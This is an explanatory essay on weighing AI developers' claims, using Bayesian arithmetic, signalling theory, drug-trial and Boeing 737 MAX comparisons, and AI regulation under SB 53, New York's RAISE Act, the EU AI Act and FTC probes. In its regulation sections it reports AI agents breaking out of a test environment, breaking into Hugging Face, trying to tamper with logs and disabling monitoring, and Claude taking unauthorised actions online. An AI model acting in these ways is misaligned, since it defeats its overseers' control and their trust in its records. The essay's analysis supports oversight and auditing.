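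The ledger and Todd also measure different things. The ledger counts a forecast that comes true a month late as a failure, the same as one that never comes true. Todd measures how far off a forecast was, so the month-late forecast would look nearly perfect. Both could be right, since leaders may often miss their dates while what they describe often arrives soon afterwards.

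## How much a developer's word should change a belief

The value of a developer's statement depends on how many times more likely the developer is to make it if it is true than if it is false. A developer that calls all its products safe will usually be right if most of them are, but its statements won't help anyone identify a dangerous one. Nobody has measured that ratio for AI developers, but economists have studied what makes it large or small, and research on drug companies and Boeing gives some idea of what happens when companies judge their own products.

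### The arithmetic

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. A 90% chance that a product is safe means odds of 9 to 1. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the product is safe before hearing the developer's statement, and the posterior odds are those after hearing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the developer would make the statement if the product were safe, divided by the probability that the developer would make it if the product were unsafe.

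Suppose that a developer calls 99% of safe products safe, but also 90% of unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1, so the odds rise from 9 to 9.9 and belief in safety rises from 90% to about 91%. An outside audit that passes 95% of safe products and 20% of unsafe ones has a ratio of 4.75, and a pass raises the same belief to about 98%. All these numbers are invented:

| Evidence | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | A 90% belief in safety becomes |
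|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer says "safe" | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 91% |
| Developer doesn't say "safe" | 1% | 10% | 0.1 | 47% |
| Product passes audit | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 98% |
| Product fails audit | 5% | 80% | 0.06 | 36% |

The developer in this example calls nearly everything safe, so its assurance should hardly change a listener's belief. If it declines to call something safe, listeners should become much more worried.

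Admissions can be far more informative than assurances. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer had a serious incident last month, that developers disclose half of such incidents, and that they report one by mistake in only 0.5% of the months without one (these numbers are invented too). A disclosure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.005 = 100, which raises the probability of an incident from 10% to about 92%. Silence has a ratio of about 0.5, which lowers the probability from 10% to only about 5%. If developers disclosed 90% of incidents, silence would lower it to about 1%.

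Likelihood ratios can be multiplied together only if the pieces of evidence are independent given whether the claim is true. Someone who was 90% sure a product was safe, heard the developer say so ten times, and multiplied the odds by 1.1 each time would end up 96% sure. But a developer willing to call an unsafe product safe once will probably do so ten times, so the repetitions add almost no evidence.

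### Cheap talk

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't and wants a somewhat different decision from the one the listener would make if fully informed. Economists call the speaker's claims cheap talk because making them has no direct effect on either side's payoff. The paper shows that the speaker can't credibly pass on everything they know. In equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the speaker reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. The listener can generally learn more when the two sides' interests are closer.

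For example, suppose that a product's safety score could be anything from 0 to 1, with every score equally likely. Customers want their reliance on the product to equal its score, but the developer wants it to be 0.1 higher. If customers believed exact scores, the developer would overstate them. At most two messages can be credible, "poor" for scores below 0.3 and "good" for scores above. Customers respond to each message by relying on the product at the average score for that range, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer whose true score is 0.3 wants a reliance of 0.4, which is halfway between those averages, so either message suits it equally. It prefers "good" if its score is higher and "poor" if its score is lower, so it has no reason to lie.

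The developer could credibly distinguish seven ranges if it wanted only 0.01 of extra reliance, but nothing it said would be informative if it wanted 0.25 or more. This suggests a less cynical explanation of puffery: vague praise may be all a biased speaker can credibly say. The model assumes that customers know how biased the developer is and that lying carries no penalty. Neither assumption quite holds for AI developers, which can be sued or investigated for false statements.

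### Costly signals

A claim is more credible when making it falsely would harm the speaker. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) illustrates this with an example about education. One group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2, but employers can't tell them apart. Reaching education level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone who has reached a level y* and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers are better off not reaching y* if 2 − y* < 1, and the more productive workers are better off reaching it if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. Employers can then identify the more productive workers, even though education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example.

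A costly signal supports a developer's safety claim only if it costs more to send when the claim is false. An advertising campaign about safety costs the same whether or not the product is safe, but a guarantee costs more if the product is unsafe. Suppose a developer promises to pay $10 million if outside testers find a serious failure within a year, and the chance of this is 5% for a safe product and 60% for an unsafe one. The guarantee would cost an average of $0.5 million for the safe product and $6 million for the unsafe one. If it brings in $3 million of extra sales, only a developer with a safe product gains by offering it. The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company's £100 offer looked like a signal of this kind, but the company then refused to pay, so a guarantee is weak evidence unless a court will enforce it.

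A developer that withholds a model it calls dangerous loses sales whether or not the warning is sincere. If it believes the warning, it also expects withholding to prevent attacks and lawsuits, so it has more reason to withhold the model. Withholding is therefore some evidence that the developer believes its warning, though the belief could still be wrong.

Spence noted that most job applicants are in the market too rarely to build a reputation for accurate signals. AI developers make public claims every week, so their reputations could largely replace costly signals as a guide to whether to believe them, provided someone tracks which claims came true.

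### Silence and selective truth

A different branch of the theory assumes that speakers can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1979), an early version of the argument, found that buyers assume any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable.

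Suppose five developers have audit scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. If all stay silent, customers assume each has the average score, 70, so the two with higher scores publish them. The average of the remaining three is 60, so the developer with 70 publishes too. That leaves an average of 55, so the developer with 60 publishes. This process, which economists call unravelling, leaves only the developer with 50 silent, and customers can infer that its score is the lowest.

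Unravelling stalls if customers don't know whether the developer has any evidence to withhold. Suppose that 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and that developers have tested half of the dangerous ones and half of the safe ones. They publish the 40 good results and withhold the 10 bad ones. Of the other 60 models, 20 (33%) are dangerous. If developers had tested every model, the only models without published results would be the 20 dangerous ones, and customers would know to distrust them. A developer can therefore protect itself by not running a test. For the same reason, silence about containment failures was weak evidence in early 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet noticed most of theirs.

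Even a developer that publishes only true results can mislead by choosing which ones to publish. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model costs less over its lifetime than *some* of its competitors. A sensible buyer would ask about the others. A developer can also benefit from choosing the test. Suppose that 20 of 100 products are safe and that customers buy only products that are at least 50% likely to be safe. A perfect test would pass 20 products. An easier test that passed the 20 safe products and 20 unsafe ones would double sales, because even customers who understood the test perfectly would still buy. Half the products sold would then be unsafe, without the developer having lied.

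Speakers rarely make a statement against their own interest unless it is true, which is why the disclosure in the earlier example had such a high likelihood ratio. But it is not always clear which statements are against interest. A warning that a model is dangerous may also advertise its power, and a notice that a chatbot makes mistakes helped OpenAI win a defamation case. An admission is also good evidence that the admitted event happened, but much weaker evidence that nothing worse did. Anthropic was right about all three break-ins it first reported, but that report did not include a fourth.

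### Deceit, motivated reasoning and ignorance

The likelihood ratio depends only on how often developers make false statements, but knowing their reasons helps us predict the next statement and decide what would make it more reliable. A speaker who lies knows the truth, so penalties and access to internal documents should help. A motivated reasoner believes the claim, but demanded less evidence for it than they would have for an unwelcome one. Penalties for lying do little to correct this bias, because the speaker doesn't expect to be caught in a lie. A reviewer with no stake in the answer helps more. Someone who is honestly ignorant needs better tests.

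Anthropic made an honest mistake when it told Claude that Claude had no internet access. OpenAI's decision to trust positive user feedback over testers' concerns before the April 2025 update looks like motivated reasoning, though it could have been an ordinary misjudgement. Meta's 2023 denial that models store copyrighted data is harder to classify, because its lawyers may have been using "store" in a narrow sense.

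The direction of a developer's errors can help distinguish ignorance from lies or motivated reasoning. An ignorant but unbiased speaker should make mistakes in both directions, while lies and motivated reasoning mostly favour the speaker. If errors were equally likely in either direction, nine or more out of ten would favour the company only about 1% of the time. The test is less reliable than that figure suggests, because people look harder for errors that embarrass a company, and because a company that fails to notice an incident will always seem to have erred in its own favour, even if nobody there was biased.

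### Drug companies that test their own drugs

Medicine has the best data on companies that produce evidence about their own products. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and four colleagues published Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which combines 75 papers comparing studies sponsored by drug and device makers with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. A risk ratio of 1.27 in the table means that the result was 27% more common in industry-sponsored studies:

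| Result | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product works | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |

The researchers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate on whether products work, low on conclusions and very low on harms. The weak evidence on harms limits the comparison with AI safety, because the interval for harms is wide enough to be consistent with either a large bias or none.

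Industry-sponsored studies were at least as good on the standard measures of method, and better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. The bias must therefore come from something the usual checklists miss. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several possibilities, including how sponsors frame the question, which results they report and how they "spin" the conclusions. A long and technically careful system card could be biased in the same ways.

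We can't tell from the figure of 1.27 how much to discount a sponsored trial. Suppose that half of drugs work, and that independent trials give favourable results for 80% of those that work and 20% of those that don't. Half of independent trials are then favourable, compared with 63.5% of sponsored ones (1.27 times as many). If the extra favourable results all came from drugs that don't work, sponsored trials would give favourable results for 47% of those drugs. The likelihood ratio of a favourable result would fall from 4 to 1.7, so it would raise a 50% belief that a drug works to 63% instead of 80%. But sponsors might be testing better drugs. If about 73% of their drugs worked, 63.5% of their trials would be favourable without any bias. Lundh and colleagues concluded that there is a bias, but its effect on the likelihood ratio could be anywhere between these extremes.

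A later study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Scientists may cite successful trials more often, which would inflate both figures. Results favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials with a publicly available protocol and 84% of those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Publishing the method may not prevent bias if the sponsor still chooses the question.

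Sponsors' conclusions matched their results only 0.83 times as often as other researchers' conclusions did, which is probably the most useful result for readers of AI developers' reports. The numbers in a report therefore deserve more trust than its summary. Galactica fits this pattern, since Meta's paper gave unflattering scores that the company's chief scientist left out of his launch message.

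### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, check on its behalf whether the company's aircraft meet the rules. Two new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor on each plane triggered MCAS, software that pushed the nose down.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff, documents four cases in which Boeing employees authorized to represent the FAA failed to represent its interests. In 2013, one representative agreed to play down MCAS as a new function. Boeing feared that presenting it as new would raise costs and lead to more scrutiny and pilot training. Four representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS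 activated in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered "catastrophic". The investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016, another representative worried about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, both of which contributed to the 737 MAX crashes, but raised these concerns only inside Boeing. In a company survey that year, 39% of the representatives who answered said they felt "undue pressure".

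The committee staff blamed several causes, including faulty assumptions by engineers, pressure to save time and money, and concealment. Boeing wrongly expected pilots to cope with an MCAS malfunction. This may have been an honest mistake, or Boeing may have assumed it because it was convenient. Boeing's failure to tell pilots that MCAS existed is much harder to excuse.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, told reporters that the aircraft "was compliant and not safe" (Good Morning America). Similarly, an AI developer could follow its own safety framework fully and its system could still be unsafe.

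The FAA later found a good way to test whether it could trust Boeing again. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that from September 2025 Boeing and the FAA took weekly turns at the final safety checks on new aircraft. Their findings were similar, so in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing take over the checks on all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. But Boeing knew it was being tested. The checks also concerned whether each finished aircraft was fit to fly, whereas MCAS was a design flaw that both Boeing's and the FAA's inspectors could have missed on every aircraft.

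### Where the comparisons fail

Researchers can compare sponsored and independent drug trials because most trials declare their funding and many have similar designs. AI developers and outsiders rarely run the same test on the same version of a model, so there is no AI equivalent of the 1.27 figure from drug trials. Many of the developers' assurances aren't test results. Drug companies and Boeing also had to satisfy a regulator before selling anything, which gave them a stronger reason to be careful and perhaps to conceal problems.

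Some claims about AI are easier to check than claims about drugs. Repeating a drug trial takes years and many patients, but anyone with an account can test whether a chatbot does what its developer announced. This probably makes false claims about ordinary abilities less dangerous than false claims about a drug. But for claims about internal tests, stored training data or unreleased models, outsiders depend on the developer about as much as the FAA depended on Boeing.

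The 737 MAX is also a biased example because it is a famous failure. The crashes show how self-certification can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails. The inspector general described the FAA's safety record as historically excellent, and most of Boeing's delegated checks led to no accident.

### Objections to learning from the record

Well-known claims about AI have the same bias. Suppose that developers make 1,000 checkable claims and that 50 are false. If reporters cover 60% of the false ones and 2% of the true ones, the public hears about 30 false claims and 19 true ones. Developers then appear to be wrong 61% of the time, when the real figure is 5%. No complete list of claims exists, so nobody can correct the figure by counting the unreported ones.

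This bias can distort comparisons between kinds of claim less than it distorts overall rates. In the example, the reporters' selection multiplies the apparent odds that a claim is false by 30 (0.60 ÷ 0.02). If that factor were the same for every kind of claim, the least reliable kind would still look the least reliable. But it probably varies, because failures by OpenAI get more attention than failures by a smaller company, and a chatbot that produces antisemitic posts is more newsworthy than an exaggerated test score.

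Developers also differ, so judging one by another's record seems unfair. When Reuters tested four companies' chatbots with requests for degrading images, Grok usually complied and the other three always refused. But most companies have too few checked claims to be judged separately. A reasonable compromise is to start from the industry's record and adjust it for each company's own. If about 80% of the industry's assurances held up, a forecaster could treat each company as if it had already made ten assurances and kept eight. A company that then kept three out of three would score 11 out of 13, or 85%, and one that kept none of three would score 8 out of 13, or 62%. Ten is an arbitrary number, and it should be smaller if companies differ a lot.

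Insiders know more than outsiders, and their forecasts are sometimes more accurate. In Todd's scoring of recent forecasts, company leaders came closer than superforecasters did. But an insider's statement is informative only if the insider would have said something else had the facts been different. If a developer knows exactly which of its products are unsafe but calls 90% of those products safe, its safety claims are less informative than a mediocre audit. The same developer's unguarded emails might be extremely informative.

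Outsiders make mistakes as well. In the invented audit above, 90 of 100 products are safe, and the audit wrongly fails 4.5 of them on average while catching eight of the ten unsafe ones. More than a third of the failures are therefore false alarms. Independence from industry doesn't guarantee quality either. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* assessed reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry sponsorship, but 20 of those 23 had a high risk of bias. Some outsiders, such as rival companies and lawyers for people suing a developer, also have their own interests. Forecasters should apply the same arithmetic to outsiders' statements.

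### A fair register of claims

A public register of developers' claims and their outcomes could remove much of the guesswork. Its compilers would need to decide which claims to include before knowing how they turned out. They could take every system card, launch post, safety framework and sworn statement from a fixed list of developers, or a random sample if there were too many. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* explains that systematic reviews set their criteria in advance for this reason, and that reviews without such criteria "should be viewed as opinion pieces".

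For each claim, the compilers would record the exact words, the speaker, the date and what result would count against it. They would split compound sentences, as in the scoring of Galactica, and keep the original wording of any promise the developer later rewrote. Two people would extract and score each claim separately, as Cochrane's reviewers did, ideally without knowing which company had made it. Wang and colleagues' scorecard, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, is a partial model because it gives a reason for each score, so readers can see and dispute its judgements. Stability AI, for instance, received no point for sharing safety information because the partnerships it had cited were mainly commercial.

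Developers should be able to challenge a verdict. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a procedure for model tests that a register could borrow. Each submission includes its evidence, an independent evaluator repeats 2% of the tests, and a governing body settles disputes and records the outcome. The evaluator checks every organisation at least once per cycle and otherwise focuses on scores near a critical limit. A register would need to recheck more than 2% of its entries. With 1,000 entries, 2% is only 20, and if 5% of all entries were wrong, a random sample of 20 would contain no errors about 36% of the time.

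The scoring method should depend on the kind of claim. Forecasts with probabilities can receive a Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Other claims would get one of the four verdicts, with unresolved claims counted and shown.

A list of claims still wouldn't be enough to calculate likelihood ratios, because it omits the cases where developers didn't make a claim. Suppose auditors examine 100 products and find 80 safe and 20 unsafe. Developers had said that 97 of the products were safe, including 79 of the safe ones and 18 of the unsafe ones. About 81% of those assurances were true, barely more than the 80% of all products that were safe, and the likelihood ratio is only 1.1. The compilers would therefore also need a list of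 products or incidents chosen independently of the developers' claims, and would have to look up what each developer had said about them.

Developers might respond to a register by saying less or being vaguer. To discourage this, the compilers could publish each company's verdicts alongside the share of its statements that were too vague to score. They would also have to score critics' claims by the same rules, or developers would have good reason to dismiss the project.

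### Adjusting a forecast

Until someone builds such a register, forecasters have to choose likelihood ratios by judgement. The following are rough starting points for someone with no other information about the developer:

| What the developer says | Suggested likelihood ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Our training is lawful", in a disputed case | about 1 | Its lawyers would argue this anyway |
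| "Our product is safe", with no details | 1 to 1.2 | Almost every developer would say it |
| A favourable result from its own published test | 1.5 to 4 | Readers can check the method, but the developer chose the test |
| The same result, repeated by testers with no stake | 5 to 20 | The developer's interest matters much less |
| An admission of a specific failure | 20 to 100 | Few companies would invent one |
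| Nothing about incidents | 0.5 to 1 for the chance that one occurred | The developer may not have noticed, or may not have told anyone |

What the speaker stands to gain should affect where the estimate falls within these ranges. The ratio for a favourable safety result should be lower if the result appears just before a share sale or in reply to a lawsuit, and higher if the same document contains results that embarrass the company. The speaker's interest matters most when nobody else can check the claim, and it matters little once outsiders have repeated the test.

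A test result also has to match the claim it is used to support. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that safety tests are informative, but that what they can establish depends on the number of trials and the standard of proof. For example, if 300 representative trials produce no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but rare failures are still possible. If a test uses a stand-in for real harm, that measure has to predict the harm among the people who will use the product.

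The weight a developer's promise deserves depends mainly on what the developer will have to give up to keep it, and whether the developer can rewrite it before then. A company leader's forecast of AI progress deserves about as much weight as another well-informed forecaster's, with some allowance for dates that slip. It deserves less if the leader is using it to raise money.

Forecasters can guard against their own bias by writing down, before an announcement, what they would expect the developer to say if the claim were true and if it were false. If they would expect the same announcement either way, the real one shouldn't change their forecast.

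## How regulators treat developers' statements

A regulator can rely on a developer's statement, require the developer to publish it, punish the developer if it is false, or check it. American governments have mostly used the first three approaches. The European Union has given its regulator strong powers to check, and Britain has the most practical experience testing models.

### Relying on the statement

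On 29 September 2026, technology leaders signed an agreement at the White House to regulate themselves. A day later, news emerged that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating several of their companies (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

A company that breaks such an agreement mainly risks its reputation. Relying on that risk costs the government almost nothing, but it works badly for claims that customers can't test. In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI that it had "failed to confirm" that its isolated test environment really was isolated, and no one outside the company could have confirmed it.

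### Requiring publication

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It follows the motto "trust but verify" from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the state's governor. The law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ calculations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them.

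SB 53 makes a voluntary promise binding, but the developer still writes the promise and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The first public dispute under the law concerned the meaning of such a promise. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with High hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

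OpenAI also said that it had no definitive test of long-range independence and relied on substitutes, which makes the allegation hard to settle. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The duty to follow a framework is much weaker than it looks if the developer can explain what the framework means after releasing the model.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The ban exempts statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer that sincerely believed a reassuring claim on flimsy evidence could still break the law. But most of the assurances that failed in 2025 and 2026, such as those about Grok's images, did not concern catastrophes on this scale.

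The same limit affects accident reports. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the threshold. That is debatable for the fourth kind, since some of the agents had tried to tamper with logs.

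Legislators created part of the gap deliberately. They limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm and added the good-faith exception, according to a summary by the California State Assembly. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. A company with $65 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in about eight minutes. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026).

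Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that SB 53 secures only "disclosure of intentions", whereas an earlier bill, vetoed by the governor, would have required audits. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) adds that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and nutrition labels have not ended obesity. These examples are weak evidence against disclosure, because a rule can help without solving the whole problem. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Required publication at least gives outsiders exact wording to check, and it makes a missing report a violation rather than an ambiguous omission.

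New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators amended it to follow California's approach more closely. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of noticing it, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

### Punishing false statements

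The FTC can act against a claim or omission that is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is *material*, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so a developer that advertises an untested safeguard may break the law even if the safeguard turns out to work.

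The FTC has already used this test on small AI companies. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its answers were as good as a human lawyer's, and agreed to pay $193,000. Workado claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in 2025 that the tool was 53% accurate in an independent test, little better than guessing.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors. In 2024 it fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. In 2025 it found that Presto Automation had misled investors by saying its drive-through ordering system eliminated human order-taking, when people were helping with most orders. One measurement or internal record was enough to disprove each claim. It would be much harder to prove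 that a leading developer had no reasonable basis for saying its safeguards were adequate.

The SEC's rules will matter more as developers sell shares. A company is liable to investors for a material falsehood in its share prospectus even if the falsehood was an honest mistake. That makes a statement in Anthropic's prospectus somewhat more believable than the same statement in a launch post.

The FTC began its current investigation in summer 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The investigation also covers METR, which investigated OpenAI's escaped agents, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. It requested marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy, according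 to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC said, without giving details, that people at other AI companies had received such demands too. These are demands for evidence, not accusations, so a forecaster can infer very little from them about whether any of these companies deceived anyone. They let the FTC compare what a company told customers with what its staff were telling one another.

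The FTC's biggest difficulty could be showing that a claim was material, meaning likely to affect customers' decisions. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child cares whether it handles talk of suicide safely. A subscriber would not necessarily have cancelled ChatGPT on learning that OpenAI tested unreleased models in a poorly contained environment, though a company worried about its suppliers' security might have. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

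States have moved faster. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, alleging that they concealed the dangers of ChatGPT (Fortune, 2026). The Florida Attorney General is seeking to hold Altman personally liable. A group of other states sued OpenAI in October over the safety of its chatbot.

The California Attorney General's suit of 16 November, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, argues that OpenAI misled the public by assuring people that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer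 has identified.

A complaint is one side's account, so it needs checking too. California's complaint alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's first post credited its own security team with the discovery. A court may take years to decide who is right, and by then OpenAI will have replaced every model involved.

### Checking the statement

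The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Before selling one of the most capable models in Europe, a signatory must send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. In it, the developer describes its tests and explains why it considers the risks acceptable. In most cases, the developer must also have independent evaluators test the model.

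The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company for giving it incorrect or misleading information.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
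| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $65 billion in revenue, the maximum European penalty would be almost $2 billion, nearly 2,000 times the Californian penalty for a single violation. But the AI Office has had its powers for only four months, and it depends mostly on reports that developers write. The duties also begin only when a developer puts a model on the European market, so they might not cover the internal research model that OpenAI's agents mainly used to break into Hugging Face. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares the European and American rules, finds that they agree on the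 broad outlines but not on definitions and scope. In this case, the definition used could determine whether anyone checks the model.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models directly, and its results are some of the best evidence for checking developers' claims about hacking. It has no legal power to demand a model, so a developer can refuse, or provide a version that differs from the one customers get, as Anthropic at first did with Claude Mythos Preview.

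An audit can examine the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, they verify the company's claims continuously, with enough access to catch deliberate deception. Readers could use the levels to judge how much an audit can prove. A clean result after a year of unrestricted access would be much more reassuring than one from a week of reading selected documents, which could miss a serious problem elsewhere.

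California legislators introduced AB 1 on 7 December 2026. The bill would place independent safety auditors inside the leading AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz supports the bill and writes in *RTFB* (2026) that it would bring SB 53 closer to what that law should have been, though he expects legislators to fix some technical problems.

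Whether such auditors are independent will depend largely on who chooses and pays them. Many of the Boeing employees who checked aircraft for the FAA said they felt undue pressure. AI safety experts also often move between developers, governments and research groups. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

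### Developers' case against outside access

Security is the most serious of the developers' objections. Each person with access to a model's weights is another potential target for thieves or foreign spies, and detailed results of dangerous tests could help attackers. Outsiders can also make mistakes, as AISI did when Claude took unauthorised actions on the live internet during its tests. But auditors rarely need a copy of the weights. They can question the model and read its transcripts on the developer's computers, as METR's researchers did at OpenAI. This reduces the risk of theft, though tests of hacking ability still need a properly closed environment.

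Developers also worry about trade secrets, because an auditor who learns how one company trains its models could later work for a rival. This fear is reasonable in such a small field. Confidentiality agreements and waiting periods before auditors change jobs would help. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from published documents if they describe and justify the removal and keep the original for five years. The developer first decides what to hide, but a court could later compare the published version with the original.

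The direct cost of an audit seems modest, since METR's three researchers needed only six days at OpenAI. Delay could be much more expensive. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on sale 27 days after first warning that it might be dangerous, so an eight-week audit before every release would have held it up for a month. Auditors could avoid most of this delay by examining a company's methods throughout the year and checking only what had changed before each release. Even that would burden small developers, which is a good reason to exempt them, as SB 53 does from most of its duties.

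### Do penalties discourage disclosure?

Critics of penalties argue that developers will disclose less if they can be punished for what they say. California's suit shows that this worry is realistic. Attorney General Rob Bonta cites OpenAI's own October report that some of its agents had been able to disable monitoring, while OpenAI points to such reports as proof of its openness. Another company's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to publish such reports.

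A rough calculation shows when hiding an incident pays. Suppose that an incident would cost a developer $10 million in lawsuits and lost sales once people heard about it, that outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering it anyway, and that the penalty for concealing it is $1 million. (These numbers are invented.) Reporting the incident costs $10 million, and hiding it costs an average of

0.2 × ($10 million + $1 million) = $2.2 million

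A purely self-interested developer would hide the information. The government could change that incentive by raising the penalty for concealment above $40 million, making discovery more likely through audits, or making honest reporting cheaper.

A developer can avoid penalties for false statements by saying nothing. In an online discussion of *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, one participant argued that the ban on false statements is worth having only if the law also requires developers to discuss catastrophic risk in reasonable detail. SB 53 probably does, because it requires a framework and a report on each model. The ban would be more likely to discourage disclosure on subjects where the law lets developers stay silent.

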